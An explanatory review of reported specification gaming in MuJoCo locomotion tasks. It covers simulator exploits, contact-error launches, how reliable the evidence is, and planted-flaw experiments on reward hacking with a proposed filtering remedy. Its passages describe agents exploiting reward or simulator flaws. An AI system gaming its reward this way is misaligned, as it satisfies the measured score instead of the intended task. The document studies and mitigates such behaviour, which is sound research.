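The two moments should be ones when the body is off the ground, because a simulated contact can briefly store energy, as a spring does. Checking each impact separately also helps, because friction losses over a whole episode could hide a landing that returned more energy than it received. Small surpluses are normal in any simulation with finite time steps, so the surplus has to be large compared with the one in an ordinary run.

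If the energy balance holds until just before the warning, the body gained its speed before the simulator failed. Surplus energy that appears hundreds of steps earlier and accounts for much of the kinetic energy would mean that numerical error produced the speed.

Speed alone can't establish whether a HalfCheetah moving at 50 metres per second is exploiting a numerical error, because its motors and ground friction could both allow that speed. HalfCheetah has a mass of 14 kilograms, so its kinetic energy at 50 metres per second is ½ · 14 · 50² = 17,500 joules. Its two thigh motors can each apply up to 120 newton-metres, and simulated motors keep their full torque however fast the joint turns. With both joints turning at 5 radians per second, the motors supply 1,200 watts, enough to provide that energy in about 15 seconds. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the ground allows an average acceleration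 of up to 3.9 metres per second squared, while accelerating steadily to average 50 metres per second over the episode requires 2 metres per second squared.

Zhang and colleagues may already have had suitable data. They assembled 300 recorded episodes, with returns from about 10,000 to 60,000, to test their learned models. HalfCheetah's standard observations contain every joint angle and every velocity, so recorded observations and actions would be enough to calculate the balance.

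A run with shorter simulation steps, the usual test for a simulator exploit, would be a useful second check. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for users of robot simulators, lists large joint forces, long time steps and severe collisions between a robot's own parts as causes of the same warning. It suggests testing stability with a step of 0.00001 seconds. A full HalfCheetah episode would then take 5 million simulation steps instead of 5,000, which is feasible for one run but not for training. A step of 0.001 seconds would be more practical for retraining.

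### Bodies launched by contact errors

In a related story, a Hopper, Ant or Humanoid presses a foot into the floor, or one body part into another, until the simulator throws it into the air. The mechanism is real. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) explains that MuJoCo allows bodies to overlap and pushes them apart with an impulse that grows with the depth of the overlap. A foot that sinks in gradually has to work against this push and gets back no more energy than it put in. But a foot moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in a simulation step of 0.01 seconds, so it can be above the floor at one step and deep inside it at the next without meeting any resistance. If the contact then acts like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it releases ½ · 10,000 · 0.05² = 12.5 joules as it pushes the foot out, enough to lift the 911-gram Ant about 1.4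 metres, although damping in the contact would absorb some of this energy.

The energy balance also detects this. The check is simplest with the motors off, because W is then zero and the total energy must never rise. A user of Isaac Gym, another simulator, describes such a case in *Custom IsaacGymEnvs task with a custom URDF*. Newly placed robots shot up and sideways even though the user had disabled all of the robots' actions.

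The mechanism is plausible, but there seems to be no primary report of a trained Hopper, Ant or Humanoid that learned to launch itself this way in MuJoCo. The clearest case comes from PyBullet. In *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, tingxfan posted a video of a humanoid that learned to fly when trained with PPO and a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. PyBullet's developer, Erwin Coumans, listed joint limits, excessive torques and long time steps as possible causes, but nobody in the thread confirmed the cause.

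Sources on Brax, the simulator Jabs and colleagues used, also give little support for the story. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / google/brax issues and pull requests* lists entries up to late 2025. One title reports frequent collision failures between simple shapes such as boxes and capsules, but none mentions a trained body that launches itself. In *Strange physics with humanoid model floor contact*, a Brax user found that a humanoid behaved oddly on the floor because their own code had assigned the wrong inertias to its body parts. Google Research's *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine*, which introduces Brax, includes an animation of a four-legged robot doing a forward jumping flip. It doesn't connect the flip to a contact error, and a strong robot can flip in an accurate simulation.

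Forum reports of bodies that jump or burst apart often have nothing to do with learning. *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground* describes a G1 humanoid that jumps and slides, and *Humanoid hand explodes on collision* describes a robot whose hand breaks apart when the robot falls on it. Both faults occurred in Isaac Sim without a policy that had learned to cause them. They show that such errors are common enough for an agent to find, but calling them exploits would require evidence that training made them more frequent.

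The rules of the standard tasks may help explain why launches are so poorly documented. Height earns no reward in any of them, so a launch has to carry the body forward to be worth anything. In Ant and Humanoid, a high launch also ends the episode:

- From a torso height of 0.75 metres, an upward speed of just over 2.2 metres per second takes Ant past its 1-metre limit.
- From a torso height of 1.4 metres, about 3.4 metres per second takes Humanoid past its 2-metre limit.

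An Ant that earns 5 points per step and launches itself halfway through an episode gives up 2,500 points. To make up the loss, it would have to travel 125 metres in the few steps before it rises past the height limit. Early in training, the agent would lose much less by launching, because it earns little and often falls anyway.

Hopper has no such height limit. As long as its torso stays nearly upright, a Hopper could rise or travel very fast until one of its state values exceeded 100. A launch is therefore more likely to increase total reward in Hopper than in Ant or Humanoid. HalfCheetah has no limit on torso angle or state values, so an agent that gains speed from a simulation error can keep collecting reward until the simulation's numbers overflow.

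## How the behaviors were noticed and how reliable the reports are

How researchers noticed a behavior limits what they can say about it. A launch or a cartwheel can show up in the return, the simulator's log and a video, but a limp may be visible only in the video.

### What each kind of evidence misses

People noticed the best-known cases by watching video, including the HalfCheetah on its back and the humanoid with flailing arms. Video shows posture, which the return does not record. But one video covers only one episode of one run, so it can't show how common a gait is. Watching a few more runs still leaves much uncertainty. Even if five randomly chosen runs all look normal, an odd gait could affect up to 45% of runs, because at that rate five normal runs in a row would still happen 5% of the time.

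Video can also miss or distort fast movement. Hopper acts 125 times per second, so a 30-frame-per-second video shows only about one control step in four, and a torque that reverses at every step may leave no visible trace. A HalfCheetah rolling at 50 metres per second turns about 286 degrees between actions. In a video with one frame per action, it would appear to turn about 74 degrees backwards between frames.

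An implausible return, such as 50,000 for HalfCheetah, reveals only extreme cases. A cheetah that slides along on its back at 4 metres per second would have a return of about 4,000 or slightly less. This falls within the confidence interval that Henderson and colleagues calculated for PPO, so a reader who saw only the return would have no reason to suspect the gait.

A simulator warning appears only once the simulation's numerical values have become unusable. Exploits that stay numerically stable trigger no warning, so warnings would not have revealed the slower rolling in the planner search by Zhang and colleagues. A badly built body model can also trigger a warning even if no agent has learned to exploit it.

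Action histograms show how often a policy uses each torque level but not in what order, so they can't separate jitter from slow bang-bang control. Frequency spectra can, but neither method shows posture, so neither can distinguish a cheetah running upright from one running on its back with similar torques.

A paper that reports only returns leaves out all of this, since HalfCheetah gaits that cover the same distance with the same effort get the same return. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps with 17 observations and 6 actions each, or 23,000 numbers, so saving the raw data would take less than 100 kilobytes at single precision. Anyone could later calculate the torso angle, the torque histogram and the spectrum from that file.

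### Automated tuning that records only the score

AI agents now tune learning algorithms on HalfCheetah with little human supervision, so a person is less likely to watch the result. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system called ReASearch, in which a large language model edits a training program, runs it and uses the results to choose the next edit. In one task, the system had to improve a SAC program for HalfCheetah, with ten minutes of training per experiment, and was scored on mean reward over ten test episodes.

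| Method | Mean HalfCheetah return over three runs |
|---|---|
| Original SAC program | 1,537 ± 220 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 3,986 ± 410 |
| ReASearch | 5,267 ± 480 |

Li and colleagues describe no video or gait check for this task. The tool that runs experiments returns performance metrics, and the tuning agent's own notes list only settings and scores. According to one note, a wider range of exploratory actions raised the return from 6,242 to 7,622. According to another, many changes caused catastrophic failures, with returns of about 1,700 to 1,900.

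The scores in the two notes don't show which gaits produced them. The score could have risen to 7,622 because the cheetah ran the same way but faster, or because it found a different way of moving. The failures might share a gait, such as sliding on the back, or they might be unrelated runs that happened to score alike.

Even the scores are hard to match to particular runs. Three runs with a mean of 5,267 and a spread of 480 cannot include one that returned 7,622, so the score in the notes must come from another run or a different measurement.

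Rolling is unlikely here, since the rolling agents of Zhang and colleagues scored far higher, but the cheetah could still be running upside down or lopsidedly. ReASearch also searches for whatever raises the return, and Zhang and colleagues found cartwheels through a similar search. Because ReASearch can write and run its own analysis programs, its designers could have it report the share of steps the cheetah spends upside down. For some other tasks, a second agent already checks whether code edits respect the task's constraints, but HalfCheetah has no written constraint on posture to enforce.

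### What a good report contains

A report of a strange gait is most useful if it answers these questions:

- Which algorithm produced the gait, and on which version of the task and the simulator? *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used the planning method PETS on HalfCheetah, names MuJoCo 1.50.1 and says that the version mattered when replicating papers across the field.
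- How many seeds did the researchers run, and how many showed the gait?
- Is there a video, or a measurement that identifies the movement?
- Is there code that includes the settings for that particular run?
- Did anyone test the cause by changing it and training again?
- Has another group found the same behavior with its own runs?

The table applies these questions to the main cases. It grades the evidence that a gait occurs separately from the evidence for its cause, because a report can show that a gait occurs without explaining it. Evidence that a gait occurs is strong if measurements or video cover several runs. It is fair if they cover only one run or selected runs, or if several groups describe the gait only in words. Evidence for the cause is strong if changing the suspected cause changed the behavior, fair if experiments bear on it indirectly, and weak if there is only an argument.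 The table lists code only where a release is known, so code may also exist for cases without an entry.

| Case | Algorithm and task | Runs and evidence | Found by others | It occurs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated torques | MPO, Control Suite (Seyde and colleagues) | torque histograms on several tasks | partly, since two-valued policies also scored well for another group | strong | strong |
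| Saturated torques | SAC without entropy bonus, Gym Humanoid (Wang and colleagues) | recordings of one joint | not on the same task | fair | fair |
| Jitter | PPO, SAC and TD3 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d | smoothness scores, 5 to 11 seeds where stated | yes, several groups | strong | fair |
| Standing still | TD3, PyBullet Walker2D (Reda and colleagues) | averaged curves, ten seeds per bonus | yes, with random search in MuJoCo | fair | strong |
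| Uneven legs | PPO, PyBullet Walker2D (Abdolhosseini and colleagues) | joint measurements, video, code | yes, on other bodies | strong | fair |
| Humanoid walking backwards | evolution strategies and random search, Gym Humanoid | descriptions, no count | yes, two groups | fair | weak |
| HalfCheetah on its back | NAF, version unknown (Irpan) | one video | partly, with PPO and with a planner | fair | weak |
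| Flailing arms | distributed PPO, DeepMind's own humanoid (Heess and colleagues) | selected videos, no count | similar movements on one other robot | fair | weak |
| Cartwheels | PETS, HalfCheetah version 3 (Zhang and colleagues) | returns, log warning, video; five seeds for each tuned setting | no known case | strong | weak |
| Travel by vibration, dragged legs, launches | none of the five tasks | no primary report | no | none | none |

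The cartwheels were the hardest case to grade. The evidence that they happen is better than for almost any other strange gait, and includes a named task version, repeated runs, a video and a warning in the log. But nobody has published the energy balance or the finer simulation that would show where the speed came from, so the cause gets the lowest grade for a documented case.

Repeating the cartwheels may also be difficult. Some tuning methods changed the settings during training. Zhang and colleagues warn that such schedules don't transfer even to new runs on the same task, although some of their own new runs did overflow. Another group could therefore copy a schedule and see no cartwheels without disproving the report. Lambert and colleagues write that fixed settings transfer better, so an attempt to repeat the result should start with those.

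Irpan's video alone would be weak evidence for the upside-down HalfCheetah, but two other reports make it more credible. Zhou and colleagues reported the body ending up on its back with a modified PPO, and Guzman and colleagues reported it with a planner. Neither repeated Irpan's run, but the three cases together show that quite different control methods can produce the behavior.

Saturated torques need two rows because they probably have different causes in the Control Suite and on the Gym Humanoid. The reward explanation is well tested in the Control Suite, but failed learning fits the Gym Humanoid better.

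The grade for flailing arms may seem low for such famous footage, but ten articles about one selection of clips add no further runs.

### How the list of examples came about

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and her colleagues maintain a public spreadsheet of specification gaming, where many readers learn of these cases. In April 2020, they wrote that it held about 60 examples, which they had gathered from older lists and other researchers' contributions. Anyone can submit a case through an online form.

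An April 2024 copy of the *Specification Gaming Examples* spreadsheet contains 62 entries. Twelve credit a 2018 collection of stories about digital evolution by Lehman and colleagues, and ten credit a web page by the writer Gwern Branwen, so more than a third come through two earlier collections. Each entry has fields for a title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source and the person who passed it on, but none for the number of runs, the share affected, the task version or a tested cause. Only 28 entries link to a video or image.

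The original-source field lets readers check the description, but the list does not grade the strength of the evidence. A social media remark about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards gets the same kind of row as a peer-reviewed experiment.

Deciding what belongs on the list also takes judgment. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Only one entry, the cartwheeling HalfCheetah, concerns any of the five standard bodies.

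### The cartwheeling HalfCheetah, retold

Zhang and colleagues were studying how to tune the settings of a learning algorithm, and the cartwheels were a by-product. In the introduction, they present the case as a success, with an agent that performs so well that it "breaks down" the simulator. But in one plot they treat it as a software fault, marking where test runs began to encounter "a bug in Mujoco".

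The blog post by Lambert and colleagues puts the cartwheels at the center and changes the account in two ways:

- It calls the solution exploitative, yet also treats it as evidence that existing algorithms have unused potential.
- It says that PETS breaks MuJoCo once it has had enough tuning. In the paper, only some runs overflowed.

The April 2024 copy of the list changes the wording again. Its entry, titled "Half Cheetah spinning", describes a model-based algorithm that exploits a "maximum forward velocity" reward, "resulting in overflow error and visual hilarity". This attributes the behavior to the reward instead of the simulator. The phrase "maximum forward velocity" is also misleading, because the task rewards forward speed at every step, minus a control cost, and not the highest speed reached. The entry omits the tuning, which was the subject of the paper, and a reader could easily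 conclude that every run ended in an overflow.

The list credits a Twitter post by Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, so its wording may come from that post. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert also proudly notes the case's place on the list and uses it to introduce simulator exploitation. People have therefore used the same video as an example of good tuning, a flawed reward and a flawed simulator.

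The right fix depends on which of these interpretations is correct. For example, adding a posture term could fix a flawed reward, and shortening the time steps could fix a flawed simulator. Readers can't tell from any of the retellings which interpretation is correct.

### Irpan's essay and its sources

Irpan's essay is also a collection of examples, and in a June 2018 note he asks readers who cite one to cite the paper it came from.

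One of his examples shows how well this can work. A robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward for the lifting stage depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Irpan credits a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues. The list cites the same paper as the original source and credits Irpan with passing the example on.

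The retellings still omit that the researchers solved the problem. Irpan writes that Popov and colleagues got the stacking to work and that tipping was one of several failure modes. The list says only that the agent learned to flip the block instead of lifting it, and the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues says that the agent simply flipped the block to collect the reward.

Irpan's request is hard to meet for the upside-down HalfCheetah. He describes the video as an implementation of NAF but names no paper for the run, so the run can't be traced past his essay. Citing the original NAF paper would be a mistake, because it would attribute the failure to researchers who may never have seen it.

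Irpan also admits that some of his stories are secondhand and that he has seen no video of them. The admission covers three anecdotes about faulty rewards:

- An agent that had to navigate a room learned to leave it at once, because ending the episode was better than collecting negative reward.
- A robot arm that had to reach a point above a table knocked the table over, which moved the point to the arm.
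- A robot hand that had to hammer in a nail punched it instead, and after a change to the reward it threw the hammer at the nail.

A video shows the HalfCheetah's gait, so that report is more than hearsay, but the video isn't evidence for Irpan's explanation of the gait.

Irpan says that none of the three anecdotes sounds implausible to him, given how often reinforcement learning has failed for him. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but people often repeat plausible stories without checking them.

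### Why the collected cases cannot give a rate

The number of published cases of a behavior depends on three things:

published cases = N · p · s

The number of published reports of a behavior is roughly the product of three things: how many training runs people have carried out, the share of those runs that show the behavior, and the chance that someone notices such a run and publishes it. Nobody knows the number of runs, and the chance of noticing and publishing varies enormously between behaviors, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a behavior is.

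Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 100 end with the body on its back and 5,000 end with it standing still. If researchers publish 5% of the first kind and 0.01% of the second, readers will see five of the first and probably no more than one of the second. Standing still, the duller failure, would seem much rarer even though it happened 50 times as often.

Lambert's account of the cartwheels is an example of this selection. The paper became widely known through a viral Twitter thread, and he calls the solution in the video "quite a flashy solution". Irpan chose his papers for their compelling negative examples and left out the positive ones. He says he mostly cites work from a few prominent laboratories because it is the most visible to him. He also says that positive results are easier to write a story around, although researchers run into negative ones most often.

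The opposite bias also exists. If researchers rarely watch their trained agents, they miss strange gaits that earn ordinary returns, and s is close to zero for those gaits. The published cases could therefore make strange gaits seem either more common or less common than they are. Krakovna and colleagues write that their list demonstrates the magnitude of the problem and the sheer number of ways to game an objective. The list supports the second claim much better than the first, because a list can show variety without showing frequency.

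To estimate how often a gait occurs, researchers need to inspect every run in a fixed set, regardless of the outcome. With 100 seeds of one algorithm on one task, they could estimate the share of inverted gaits to within about 10 percentage points. Mania and colleagues ran 100 seeds per task and noticed several odd Humanoid gaits but did not count them.

### What a single case proves

An anecdote can be useful evidence because one clear case is enough to prove that something is possible. For example, Irpan's video disproves the claim that a reward for forward speed always produces running, however rare the behavior it shows may be.

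A designer often needs to know only that a behavior can happen. Guzman and colleagues added a limit on the cheetah's inclination without first measuring how often it turned over. Such a limit is easy to add, so it can be worth adding even for a rare fault. The rate becomes important when the fix takes a lot of work, or when someone wants to claim that one algorithm is more prone to strange gaits than another.

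The defense also requires a clear case, so the video has to show the standard body with the standard reward. Irpan's video comes without a task version. The three secondhand anecdotes in his essay aren't clear cases either, because no one can check what the agents did or what the rewards were. Even a clear case proves only that the behavior occurred, not what caused it.

### Experiments with a planted flaw

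Researchers can avoid many of these problems by adding a flaw to a task themselves, because they can then measure how often an agent exploits it and compare the result with the same task without the flaw. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) did this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* with version 5 of Ant and HalfCheetah and with Reacher, a two-segment arm task.

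| Task | Condition that triggers the false reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | the arm's tip stays in a small fixed region for 15 steps | 50 points, once |
| Ant | contact forces above 400 and speed above 3.5 m/s | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | front tip below a height of −0.23 and speed above 6 m/s | 1 point per millimetre below zero |

The Ant and HalfCheetah flaws imitate sensors that overestimate speed, one after hard impacts and the other when the sensor is too close to the ground. In HalfCheetah, one step that triggers the flaw earns at least 230 points of reward, as much as 38 steps of running at 6 metres per second. In Ant, it earns more than 4,000 points, roughly what a well-trained Ant earns in a whole episode. Triggering either flaw requires high speed, so random movements are unlikely to do it.

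Opryshko and colleagues recorded each policy's true return and its observed return, which also includes the false reward. They say that a policy update induces reward hacking if it raises the observed return but lowers the true one. This definition is much easier to apply than the general ones because the researchers wrote down the true reward in advance. They also trained a reference agent, the Oracle, on the true reward alone.

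Ordinary TD3 learned to exploit the flaws. In Ant, it ended with a lower true return than the Oracle, although both started from the same networks and data. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking high contact forces leads to unstable policies.

Their proposed remedy, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), decides whether the agent should learn from a new experience at all:

1. The agent starts with data from random movements, which almost never trigger the flaw. It trains one network to predict the reward of each action and another, the critic, to predict the later return.
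2. When a new step brings a reward that differs from the prediction by at least a set amount (2 points in Ant and HalfCheetah), the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the new step and the other without it, for the same number of updates.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current reward network and critic, which stay fixed during the comparison.
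4. If the copy that learned from the new step scores lower, the program discards the step and restarts the episode. Otherwise, it adds the step to the training data.

The score for a run of n steps is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

R is the predicted reward, Q is the critic's prediction for everything after the last step, and γ is the discount factor. If the average score of each copy is within ε of its true return, the method never accepts a step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε or rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The bound is 2ε because the two scores may be wrong in opposite directions.

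With this filter, TD3 performed about as well as the Oracle on all three tasks, with ten seeds each. Its mean on HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but within the 95% confidence interval. Training took 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah and 3 times as long on Ant.

A simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues kept the reward network fixed after the random movements and let the agent learn from its predictions without any filter. This also matched the Oracle on average in all three MuJoCo tasks, so the full method isn't necessary to prevent these particular hacks. It may be somewhat more reliable, because fewer seeds ended below the worst Oracle seed:

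| Task | Seeds below the worst Oracle seed, fixed reward network | The same count with the MCVL filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These differences are too small to be conclusive. But the counts show how many runs went wrong and by what standard, information that the reports of strange gaits lack.

Researchers who plant a flaw learn only about that flaw. TD3 finds a large artificial bonus, but that doesn't show how often agents find the small accidental errors in an unmodified simulator. The filter would probably not stop the cartwheels either. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it can let through harmful behavior that the reward network already scores highly, and a network trained on HalfCheetah's normal reward scores speed highly whether the cheetah runs or rolls.

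The true return in these experiments is also the standard Gymnasium reward. An Oracle that ran on its back or dragged a leg would count as a success if it scored well, and the published learning curves would not show the odd gait.
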